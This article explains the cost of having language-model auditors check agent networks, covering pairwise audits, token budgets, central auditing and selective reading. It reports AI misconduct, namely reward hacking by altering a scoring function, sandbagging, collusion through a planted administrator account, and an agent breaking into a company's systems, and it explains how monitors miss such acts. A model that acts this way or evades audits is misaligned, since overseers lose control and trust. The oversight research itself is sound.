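# The cost of auditing every pair of agents in language-model networks, and cheaper alternatives

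## What an audit of language-model agents is and how its cost is counted

In an audit of language-model agents, one language model reads the records that other models leave as they work and judges whether something has gone wrong. Overseers use models for this because agents produce more text than people can read. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI models in this role as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally.

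The simplest audit checks one agent at a time. Where many agents work together, an overseer may also want to check every pair, because two agents can together cause harm that does not show in either one's record. A large network has many more pairs than agents, so checking them all can be expensive, though how expensive depends partly on which cost one counts.

### Agents and their logs

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools (a web browser, a code editor, a payment system) and sending messages. An agent network is a group of agents that exchange messages or use each other's outputs. For example, a team of five agents might build software for an online shop. A planner writes a brief from the customer's request. Two writers each program one part of the software. A reviewer reads their code and approves it or sends it back, and a releaser puts approved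 code on the live website. The planner and the releaser never exchange a message, but the releaser's work depends on the brief because the writers built from it.

Each agent leaves a log, the stored record of its messages, its tool calls and, where available, its written reasoning. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a log from its tests typically includes the task instruction, the agent's running commentary and its tool calls, and fills the equivalent of dozens of pages. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that current models produce as they work through a task. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, reports that access to this reasoning was key to catching sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance,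 but made little difference for reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get a good score. METR suspects this is because a cheat has to appear in the agent's code or other output, while an agent can underperform on purpose without leaving a trace outside its reasoning.

Logs hold only part of what an overseer can examine. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of evidence: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the channels between agents. An auditor that reads text covers at most the last three, and only if someone kept the text. Taylor, summarising AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, and lists logging among the neglected parts of oversight.

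### What an auditor receives and returns

Terms for examining AI systems vary. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines a system's monitorability as how far people can work out, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence they have, what it is doing and whether it works as they intended. Most of this literature calls a model that examines an AI system a "monitor", and AISI tends to reserve "audit" for tests of a model before its release. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses "auditor" for any model that reads agents' logs and judges them. This wider usage suits agent networks, where the same model may check the same logs for the same problem before or after harm occurs.

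AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. The monitoring model may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

An audit call is one request to an auditor, including the text it reads and the verdict it returns. In the documentation of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a tool for analysing agents' logs, the simplest auditor is a prompt that asks a yes-or-no question about a log, such as whether the agent appeared to solve its task in a way the user would not have wanted. Meridian Labs warns that this example is too simple for real use. The overseer also decides how much of the log the auditor reads. By default, Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* removes the system messages (the standing instructions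 an agent works under) and keeps the reasoning and tool calls, though the overseer can remove those too. The auditor's answer may be a yes or no, a number, a category, or a structured record with several fields.

For the software team, the auditor might receive the releaser's log and the question of whether the releaser released code that the reviewer had not approved. It might return a score of 0.85, a one-sentence explanation and the log line that the score is based on.

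When an auditor scores logs, someone has to choose the threshold above which a log is flagged. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) shows one way to choose it. METR gave some agents a secret side task on top of their main task. The auditor saw the main task and the log, but not the instructions for the side task, and gave a probability from 0 to 1 that the log deserved a flag. METR then set the threshold so that 5% of the runs without a side task were flagged. With 100 such runs, the threshold falls just below the five highest scores.

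Some calls return no verdict. Hall and Thompson tried two recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as auditors, but both refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept theirs close to METR's original to allow comparison.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well an auditor separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the software team and others like it leave 1,000 logs, of which 20 contain something harmful, and the auditor produces these counts:

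| | Auditor flags the log | Auditor passes the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful logs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless logs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All logs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, only about a quarter of the flagged logs are harmful, because harmless logs are so much more common. If 5 logs in 1,000 were harmful instead of 20, the same auditor would flag about 54 logs, of which about four would be harmful.

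The invented rates are close to measured ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, METR's best auditors in the 2025 tests caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour. A year later Hall and Thompson reran those tests, adding newer models, and at the same false-alarm rate the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. They conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where an overseer must catch almost every case.

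These figures call for caution, since METR notes that its collection has few natural examples of worrying behaviour and that these lack variety. Results can also depend heavily on the test cases. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same auditor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. The METR logs record agents working on benchmark tasks, so a good detection rate on them is weak evidence that an auditor would catch harm that arises between two agents.

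### One bad agent, a spreading error, and collusion

Sometimes a single agent misbehaves and its own log shows it. For example, one of the writers might delete a test that its code keeps failing. Hall and Thompson describe a real case from METR's data, in which OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system to solve a programming problem. The model found that it shared a software library with its grading program, and it altered the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Every auditor Hall and Thompson used classified this as reward hacking, as did the human reviewers. For cases like this, one call per log can be enough.

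An error can also spread through a network without any agent intending harm. Suppose the customer's price list is in cents, but the planner writes in the brief that it is in euros. Both writers work from the brief. The reviewer checks the code against the same brief and approves it, and the releaser opens a shop that charges a hundred times too much. An auditor that reads only the reviewer's log finds a careful review. It needs the customer's request or the planner's log to find the error, and the repair has to start with the planner even though the damage appeared at the other end of the chain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, lists such cascading failures among the risks of whole populations of agents and invites work on tools that trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation.

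Collusion means that agents work together towards a goal that the system's operator did not intend, and the agents that take part form a coalition. In the software team, one writer adds a dormant administrator account to the shop's code and labels it as a testing aid. Some days later, the releaser changes a setting that activates such accounts. Testing aids and settings changes are both common, so each log looks ordinary. Someone who reads both logs can notice that the two steps together give an outsider a way in.

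*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, adds two requirements. The auditor has to analyse both what agents communicate and what they do together, whereas existing evaluations examine at most one. The operator also has to state the intended goal explicitly, so that the auditor can measure deviations from it. Otherwise, collusion is hard to tell from the cooperation the operator wanted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for human overseers, since warning signals may emerge only in the aggregate or be scattered across the parts of a system.

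In experiments reported in *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues (2026) found that as more agents coordinated an attack, an auditor that checked them one by one became less likely to catch any of them. This is evidence against relying on single logs, but it doesn't show whether pairs are the right unit to audit, since a coalition may have more than two members.

### When the audit happens, and who carries it out

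An audit can take place during a run or after it. In *Practical challenges of control monitoring in frontier AI*, Lindner, Griffin and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by what has to wait for the auditor's verdict. In asynchronous monitoring, nothing waits, and the auditor reads the log afterwards. Semi-synchronous monitoring pauses the individual agent, and fully synchronous monitoring pauses the entire deployment. For the software team, a semi-synchronous audit might stop the releaser just before code goes live while the writers keep working.

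Only an audit during the run can prevent the harm it finds. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI added live monitoring to its own tests in 2026, after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained action against real people. An audit after the run can instead use the complete logs. These help in detecting collusion, because the log of the writer who planted the dormant account contains little of interest until the releaser has acted.

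Audits also differ in who makes the judgments. In central auditing, one overseer collects all the records and judges them. The alternative is to spread the work among the agents, as the software team already does in a small way when its reviewer reads the writers' code. Central auditing requires someone to have access to every log. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants methods that still work when overseers see only part of what happens and when the agents have different owners. It notes that relying on a central mechanism is sometimes undesirable or infeasible.

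### Calls, tokens, delay and human review

Overseers can count the cost of an audit in calls, tokens, delay or hours of human review. A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word, that AI companies use to measure and price the use of their models. The four measures often increase together, but one can increase without the others.

Suppose each of the five agents leaves a log of 40,000 tokens. An overseer who sends the logs one at a time makes five calls and pays for about 200,000 tokens of reading. Sending all five logs in a single request takes only one call, but the bill barely changes because the auditor reads the same text. If a log is too long for the auditor to read at once, the overseer has to split it into pieces, which Inspect Scout has built-in support for. That log then takes several calls, with little more text to read.

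The number of tokens can also rise while the number of calls stays the same, because an auditor may reason at length before it answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak auditor watching a strong agent did better when it could use more compute for each verdict. Detection also improved when the overseer asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the auditor the reasoning behind the agent's answers. These questions also cost money, but a count of audit calls would leave them out.

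Audit calls also differ in how much computation they use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The later layers are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a human response. An investigative agent may make dozens of model requests per case, so "one audit" at that layer can use far more computation than one audit by the reviewer.

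Delay depends on how much of the work runs at the same time. If all five calls go out together, the overseer gets all the verdicts in about the time the slowest call takes, but still pays for all five. Providers limit how much can run at once by capping the number of tokens a customer may process per minute. Hall and Thompson report that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher cap when it investigated the 2026 Hugging Face incident. A few minutes' delay hardly matters in an audit after the run, but it lengthens every release when the releaser is waiting for permission.

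The time needed for human review depends on the number of flags, not the number of calls. At 20 minutes per flag, a person would need nearly 22 hours to review the 65 flags in the table, and more than 16 of those hours would go to harmless logs. An auditor that is cheaper to run but has a higher false-alarm rate can therefore cost more overall, and human review may become the bottleneck well before the token budget runs out.

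Each of these costs also depends on the number of agents in the network. If doubling the number of agents doubles a cost, as with one audit call per log, the cost grows linearly. If it roughly quadruples the cost, as with one call per pair, the cost grows quadratically.

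## Why checking every pair needs quadratically many calls

A pairwise audit makes a separate call for every pair of agents. Each of n agents can form a pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, once for each member, so the audit needs n(n − 1)/2 calls. That is 10 calls for the five-agent software team, 45 for a network of 10 agents, and 4,950 for a network of 100. Adding a 101st agent adds 100 calls, one for each agent already there.

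### How many tokens the pairs take

To check a pair of agents for collusion, the auditor has to read at least both agents' logs. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for reviewing coding agents, uses similar calls, but its judge compares how well two agents did the same task and does not look for collusion. Each call includes both agents' full records and an earlier review of each agent on the quality being compared.

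Since every agent belongs to n − 1 pairs, the auditor reads every log n − 1 times. If each log has L tokens, the audit reads n(n − 1)L tokens, compared with nL for a single pass over the logs. The table assumes logs of 10,000 tokens and doesn't count the auditor's instructions and answers.

| Agents | Calls, one per agent | Calls, one per pair | Tokens, each log read once | Tokens, every pair read |
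|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 1 million | 99 million |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 719,400 | 12 million | 14.4 billion |

An overseer can shorten what the auditor reads. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an auditor that reads only the passages where several agents' reasoning diverges. It used 973 tokens per problem, against 1,762 for a judge that read everything. A saving of that size would reduce the 99 million tokens for 100 agents to about 55 million. But shorter logs only reduce the tokens per call. The number of calls would still grow quadratically, so a network of about 135 agents would need 99 million tokens even with the shorter logs.

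### Rounds, repeated votes and larger coalitions

One call per pair is the minimum, and agents that work in rounds may need an audit after each round. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a group of agents talked for four rounds before voting, and the only informative way to test a collusion detector was to score every attempt before the vote.

Auditors' scores for the same input also vary from one answer to the next. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) averages five answers for each score from most of its auditors. The order of presentation may matter too. When language models graded each other's answers on a ten-point scale in *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), the answer always shown first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was shuffled. That answer always came from the same model, so the gap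 may partly reflect that model. Still, a careful overseer might present each pair in both orders.

Checking every pair of 100 agents takes 4,950 calls at one call per pair. Using four rounds, with five votes for each of two orders, multiplies that by 40, to 198,000 calls. Each extra verdict is also another chance of a false alarm.

Checking coalitions larger than pairs raises the count much further. A network of 100 agents has 161,700 possible groups of three. Across all sizes, each of the n agents is either in or out of a coalition, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Removing the empty group and the n single agents leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1. That is 1,013 coalitions for 10 agents, 1,048,555 for 20, and a 31-digit number for 100. The total grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each new agent. Larger groups can require too much computation even in modest experiments. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting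 the Best!* (2025), in which models grade one another's answers, tried grading them singly, in pairs and in fours, but ran only half of the groups of four because of the computation required.

A pairwise audit will find a larger coalition if two of its members' logs together reveal it, but sometimes no two do. Pramod and colleagues describe an attack in which one agent splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests and sends each to a different agent. If the harm shows only when three of the pieces are combined, no pair of receiving agents reveals it. The researchers suggest watching the sending agent's log, since it contains all the requests. One call on that log can then reveal harm that thousands of calls on pairs of receiving agents would miss.

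### When every pair needs its own call

The case for checking every pair assumes that any two agents might collude, including through a hidden channel. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the hidden coalition can have any size from one agent to all but one, and the detector has access to the public discussion and each agent's internal activations but not to the coalition's private messages. An overseer with this access cannot skip a pair just because its members never seem to talk, since they could be colluding in private.

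Even this assumption forces a quadratic number of calls only if a reader needs both logs to see the evidence and the auditor reads at most two logs at a time. The detector in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* computes a score for each agent in each round. For 100 agents and four rounds, that would mean 400 scores, a tiny fraction of the number of possible coalitions. Whether such scores catch collusion is a separate question from how many are needed.

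If each agent's log contains enough evidence on its own, an audit needs only one call per agent. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a defence for agent networks, accordingly gives the cost of auditing every agent as proportional to the number of agents. It audits only a selected share of them and describes the resulting cost as sub-linear. If that share is fixed, however, the cost still grows in proportion to the number of agents, with a smaller multiplier.

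An auditor can also check messages one at a time. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes an auditor that makes one call to a small model for every new message and tool call. The model receives only that action, without any history or information about who the agent is. If each of 100 agents produces 40 messages and tool calls, the auditor makes 4,000 model calls, and doubling the number of agents would double that total. The number of calls would grow quadratically only if the agents' own traffic did, for example because every agent wrote separately to every other. But because the model receives only one action at a time, it cannot connect the writer's dormant account to the releaser's later change of settings.

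One call can instead cover a joint transcript. *Colosseum* reports an experiment in which a single auditor read everything the colluding agents wrote in their private channel and posted warnings where all agents could see them. Over 40 paired runs, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 reward units. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.1. The audit also works only if the auditor can read the private channel.

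A joint transcript has to fit in the auditor's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) compare against a standard evaluator that receives the complete history of a failed task in one call and names the agent at fault. They warn that long sessions approach or exceed the context windows of current models, and one of their test systems, a trading network with 12 agents, already operates at that limit. A joint transcript for the network of 100 agents with 10,000-token logs would be a million tokens long. An overseer can also put a few logs in each call, which takes fewer calls than checking each pair separately and less room than a joint transcript.

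The remaining way to avoid quadratic growth is to check only pairs that exchange information. If each agent deals with six others however large the network grows, there are three connected pairs per agent, so 100 agents need 300 calls, and 1,200 agents need 3,600 instead of 719,400. How much this misses depends on what counts as a connection. In the software team, messages connect five of the ten pairs: the planner with each writer, each writer with the reviewer, and the reviewer with the releaser. The writer and the releaser who colluded over the dormant account are not among them. Also counting pairs in which one agent uses the other's output would add each writer with the releaser, and the planner with the reviewer, who checks code against the planner's brief. The overseer would then check eight of the ten pairs, saving only two calls.

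*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports a much larger reduction. In its simulated auctions, some bidders form a cartel and pass each other information through internal model states instead of text. With 100 bidders there are 9,900 directed pairs (counting A to B and B to A separately), but the auditor inspected only 10 or 20 exchanges, depending on the size of the cartel, which is 0.1% or 0.2% of the number of pairs. The auditor knew where to look because the experimenters had scheduled the cartel's exchanges. The result shows how few exchanges an auditor needs to inspect once the channels are known, but not how an overseer would find the channels of real colluders, who would not supply a schedule.

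### The separate cost of re-reading a history

The number of tokens an auditor reads can also grow quadratically when there is only one agent. Suppose an auditor follows a run live and rereads the whole log after each new message. It reads one message the first time, two the second, and N the Nth, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages. If a 10,000-token log has 40 messages of 250 tokens, the auditor reads 205,000 tokens, about 20 times as many as in a single reading. The number of calls grows only linearly, with one call per message, but the number of tokens grows with the square of the log's length because each call is longer than the last.

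Pramod and colleagues give a formula that covers both this auditor and cheaper ones:

Cost = κ_in · Σ ℓ(V_t) + κ_out · N_s · Σ ℓ(o_t)

- Σ adds up the values over all decision points t, the messages at which the auditor gives a score.
- V_t is the auditor's view at that point, meaning the part of the transcript that it reads, and ℓ(V_t) is the length of the view in tokens.
- o_t is what the auditor writes at that point, an explanation and a score, and ℓ(o_t) is its length.
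- N_s is the number of answers that the overseer averages for each score.
- κ_in and κ_out are the prices of one token read and one token written.

The size of the first sum depends on the view V_t. If V_t is only the latest message, the auditor reads each message at most once, so the first sum can't exceed the length of the transcript. If V_t is everything so far, the first sum becomes the quadratic one above. N_s multiplies only the writing, because a model run on one's own hardware can produce several answers from a single reading. The provider behind two of the commercial models in the study returned only one answer per request, so five votes would have meant making five calls and paying for the reading five times. Pramod and colleagues therefore used a single answer for those models.

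Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work and covers two ways of misusing the agent. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, an email or other tool result contains instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. The auditors differ in what they read, when they give a score, and what they judge.

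Pramod and colleagues write that the gap between the two kinds of auditor is smaller in practice than in the worst case, because the number of decision points and the lengths of real messages matter more than the formula's long-run growth. Their data support this only in part, since they report how many tokens the auditors wrote but not how many they read. The transcripts are short. In the decomposition tests, harmless transcripts average 28 messages and harmful ones 30, or 42 where harmless requests separate the harmful ones. If all messages were the same length, an auditor that re-read everything so far at every message would read the equivalent of each transcript about 14 to 22 times. Several of their auditors give scores only at the agent's own messages, which roughly halves the re-reading because those are about half of the total.

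The model that produced the main decomposition transcripts generated about 1,360 tokens for each, not counting the user's requests, so reading that output fifteen times takes roughly 20,000 tokens. Asking an auditor to reason step by step raised its output in one case from 156 to 17,577 tokens per transcript. Across the prompts and two models tested, step-by-step reasoning multiplied output between 38 and 113 times. At this transcript length, an auditor's writing can cost as much as its re-reading, or more where output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. I don't expect this to hold for agents that leave much longer logs, such as the dozens of pages AISI describes, because a log ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much re-reading.

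The benchmark's transcripts are also synthetic. One model wrote both the agent's messages and the tools' replies, so the transcripts' lengths are weak evidence of how long transcripts are in real deployments.

The extra reading does improve detection. With the false-alarm rate capped at 10%, an auditor built on Google's Gemma 4 caught 78% of decomposition attacks when it saw only the agent's current message, and 94% when it judged that message in light of everything before it. For prompt injection, the figures were 82% and nearly 100%. The evidence that the extra reading improves timing is weaker. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. On decomposition attacks, it did so in 43% of cases with the full history and 33% without it, but they had chosen the thresholds on the same data. With thresholds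 fixed beforehand, the full-history figure fell to 21%, while the other stayed at 33%, because the auditor with the full history mostly raised its first flag too early.

An auditor uses fewer tokens if it re-reads the log less often. In the 40-message example, reading the log so far after every tenth message takes 25,000 tokens instead of 205,000. Token use still grows quadratically with log length if the auditor reads after every tenth message, but linearly if it makes a fixed number of checks per run. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured how calling the auditor less often affected detection. Rules that decided when to call the auditor cut the average number of calls per run from 8.15 to 2.33, and tokens from 47,800 to 14,600. The detection rate fell from 81.5% to 72.8%, while the false-alarm rate halved from 11.8% to 5.9%. Before tuning,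 the rules made 6.64 calls per run but detected only 37% of the harmful runs, so the timing of the calls evidently mattered more than their number.

Providers can also store text a model has already processed and charge less when it is used again. When Pramod and colleagues used a model to label 229 of their transcripts, the input was 1.3 million new tokens and 9.4 million stored ones. This discount lowers the price of re-reading, but that price still grows quadratically.

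### What published claims of quadratic cost count

Several papers state that oversight or coordination among n agents scales as O(n²), meaning that it grows with the square of n. The papers differ in what they count, and few count audit calls.

Sarkar and Sarkar (2025), in *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP*, count N(N − 1)/2 links when each of N agents can talk directly to every other, which is also the number of pairs. If all messages go through a central hub, the number of links grows only linearly with N. However, a link is only a possible channel, and it adds to the cost of an audit only if someone checks it.

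*SolidWall*, an anonymous and undated manuscript, uses O(n²) to describe the amount of communication in schemes without a central authority, where all agents broadcast their results so that the others can verify them. It multiplies n² by the cost of generating text to get a total burden, and proposes small random committees that would make communication linear. It criticises central auditors for being a single point of failure and hard to deploy, but does not claim that their cost is quadratic.

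*FRACTAL* (Dan and Taliyan, 2026) estimates both messages and tokens for teams of agents that debate. A free debate among k agents over r rounds needs on the order of k²r messages. The token formula has one part for each agent's turns and another for the responses within each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. With five agents, three rounds and invented message lengths, the debate uses 16,500 tokens, while sending everything through an orchestrator with two fixed evaluators uses 9,800. The 9,800 looks too low, because the formula includes three critiques from each evaluator in total, whereas the protocol requires three on every proposal. With five proposals, the orchestrated version would use 17,000 tokens, slightly more than the debate. It would still use fewer tokens than the debate in larger teams, because its total grows linearly with the number of agents.

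Margalit and colleagues report that their peer grading needs O(K²n) calls to a judge, where K is the number of models and n is the number of questions each model writes. Twelve models wrote 35 questions each, and every model judged the answers to all 420, which took 5,040 calls in each of three test conditions. The number of calls grows quadratically with the number of models because each new model adds both a judge and a new set of questions. With a fixed list of questions, it would grow linearly, although each call would get longer as more models answered. A cap on calls per agent can also keep growth linear in peer questioning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues allow each agent at most eight model calls in that phase, so 12 agents make no more than 96.

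A central auditor can make one call per log, or a single call if all the logs fit in its context window, so none of these claims shows that it needs quadratically many calls. But if it monitors the network live and re-reads the joint history at every message, its token use grows quadratically with the number of messages. With 100 agents that each produce 40 messages of 250 tokens, there are 4,000 messages, and re-reading the history so far at each one takes about 2 billion tokens in total. That is about 20 times as many as the pairwise audit of the finished logs, and 2,000 times as many as reading each finished log once.

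## The case for one central auditor that reads everything

An overseer with access to all the logs can have one auditor read everything, because the work of reading every log once grows only linearly with the number of logs. The main reason to do this is that a more selective auditor might miss problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large groups. In an example from an OpenAI tutorial on evaluating multi-agent systems, a specialist agent may miss the same signal in run after run, and teams need to look across all the records to see the pattern.

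### What an auditor loses by skipping logs

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts a number on what an auditor can learn from a single record. The test case is an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes reveals one customer's data to another. If it states the wrong delivery address, the record can look just like a harmless one. Xu scores auditors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the auditor passes, so guessing scores 50%. An auditor that reads one record can do no better than this:

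Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of records in harmless and harmful cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no record can occur in both. If A is the set of records that the auditor passes, the auditor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The bracketed difference is at most TV for any A, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV.

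The same bound applies to an auditor that reads only one agent's log. Suppose every writer in the software team adds a test account named from a list of ten, and every releaser activates a name from that list. Honest agents choose independently, while colluding agents choose the same name. Each log on its own looks the same in both cases, so TV is 0 and even a perfect auditor can only guess. With both logs, the auditor can compare the names, which match in 10% of honest teams and in all colluding ones. TV is then 0.9, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 95%.

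Adding a log cannot lower TV, because an auditor can ignore it. The best possible auditor of the full record is therefore at least as good as the best possible auditor of any part of it, or one that reads every pair separately. This is a strong argument for full coverage, but it applies only to ideal auditors. In Xu's tests, nine language models averaged only 60.9% on leaks that a 20-line program identified perfectly. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models were old, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current auditors may come closer to the ideal.

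Reading nearly everything is feasible in at least some settings. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. But those alerts concern individual conversations, so we can infer little from them about how well such a system would find harm spread across several agents.

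### Why a fixed rule for skipping is risky

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the cost of monitoring every interaction prohibitive. Their system has one supervising model, which a simple filter calls when it detects an explicit error, repetitive or inefficient behaviour, or an overlong result from a tool. The supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's own task and the agent's recent actions. For system-wide problems, it also receives a trace of what all the agents have done. It can then correct the agent or shorten the text the agent has to read. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, the supervised team used 30% fewer tokens than the unsupervised one and solved the same share of tasks, 51%.

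The filter suits Lin and colleagues' purpose of catching mistakes and waste. But the writer and releaser who collude over the dormant account can do so without triggering it, because they need not cause an error, repeat themselves or produce a long output. Agents might also learn to avoid a fixed rule without being told it. For example, if developers train agents against the auditor's verdicts and the auditor never reads short messages, training penalises harmful plans in long messages but not in short ones. A random sample avoids both problems, because agents cannot learn a choice that the overseer has not yet made.

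Xu's experiments show how much a fixed rule can miss even when nobody is trying to evade it. The auditor compared two runs of the same request, with another customer's data changed in between. A narrow rule, which compared only the information the customer had asked for, caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. A broad rule, which flagged any difference, caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the harmless cases, because language models rarely word a response the same way twice.

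In Xu's model of this trade-off, false alarms become more likely as a response has more parts that can change. If a response has ten parts, each with a 10% chance of changing harmlessly between runs, a rule that flags any change raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of harmless cases. With 30 parts, the figure is 96%. Full coverage therefore needs an auditor that can tell which differences matter, which is a reason to use a language model instead of a mechanical comparison.

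### One standard and one record

A central auditor also applies the same instructions and threshold to every agent. If ten overseers each run their own auditor, a score of 0.7 may be alarming from one and routine from another. Each auditor also needs its own set of harmless logs to measure its false-alarm rate. With a single auditor, the overseer calibrates once and can compare scores across the network. The drawback is that any kind of problem the auditor can't detect will be missed across the whole network.

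Central auditing also leaves one file of logs and verdicts that an investigator can go back to. The 2026 Hugging Face incident shows why this matters. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an agent running on OpenAI models exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To reconstruct the intrusion, investigators recovered and analysed more than 70,000 agent messages and files. They had to read the record several times, and each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed. An overseer who had kept only the logs that looked suspicious at the time might have had nothing to go back to.

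### An auditor that chooses what to open

A central auditor with access to every log can read less by following the agents' shared conversation and opening an agent's private log only when something looks wrong. If 100 agents each have a log of 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are messages in the shared conversation, reading the conversation once takes 100,000 tokens and opening ten full logs takes another 100,000. The total is 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the million needed to read every log. An auditor that follows the conversation live, rereading all of it so far after each of ten equal rounds, uses 550,000 tokens on the conversation instead of 100,000, which removes more than half of the saving.

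This design works only if the shared conversation gives the auditor a reason to look. If two agents collude without leaving any sign there, the auditor's choice of ten logs is no better than random, and the chance that it includes both colluders is about 0.9%. A text search can improve this chance. If the auditor opens the writer's log, sees the test account and searches all the other logs for that name, it finds the releaser's change of settings. If it follows up every such account, it needs to open only one of the two colluders' logs, and the chance that its ten logs include at least one of them is 19%.

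Scale Labs, part of the AI company Scale AI, describes tools of this kind that search all the records, summarise them with cheaper models, and send a scout agent to read small samples and propose patterns to check. *SAFARI*, a system for finding the cause of agents' failures, lets a model search a log, read it in segments and keep notes between steps. On one set of logs, it beat the best earlier results by 19% with a budget of only 25,000 tokens.

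Raj and colleagues measured how much such an auditor gains from looking for more evidence. Their auditor used a reading tool to open parts of a failed run's log, then named the cause of the failure. Over three more turns, they asked it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. They asked a control version only to reconsider its answer. The table reports F1, which combines the share of the auditor's answers that are right with the share of the true answers it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The TRAIL benchmark has 148 logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens, and MegaRCA-Mix has 50 with a median of 286,000.

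| Logs | Auditor | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Searching further did best in three of the four rows. In the last, asking GPT-5.5 to reconsider helped just as much. On TRAIL, the extra turns raised the cost of Opus 4.8 from $1.59 to $3.43 per log, but the amount of distinct text it had read rose only from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens, about a quarter of a typical log. An auditor with access to everything may therefore leave most of the record unread, even after repeated requests to look further.

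These results support using one central auditor only indirectly. The auditor was told that each run had failed and had to find out why, whereas an auditor looking for collusion must first decide whether anything is wrong. The study's one benchmark consisting entirely of multi-agent runs also gave the opposite result. Asking GPT-5.5 to keep searching lowered its score from 0.516 to 0.437, because it sometimes abandoned a correct answer without new evidence. The logs in that benchmark are short, with a median of 2,400 tokens, so the auditor had usually read everything before its first answer.

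### Whether falling prices will pay for it

Supporters of full coverage can argue that its cost is a temporary problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Their work for the research group Epoch AI covers benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

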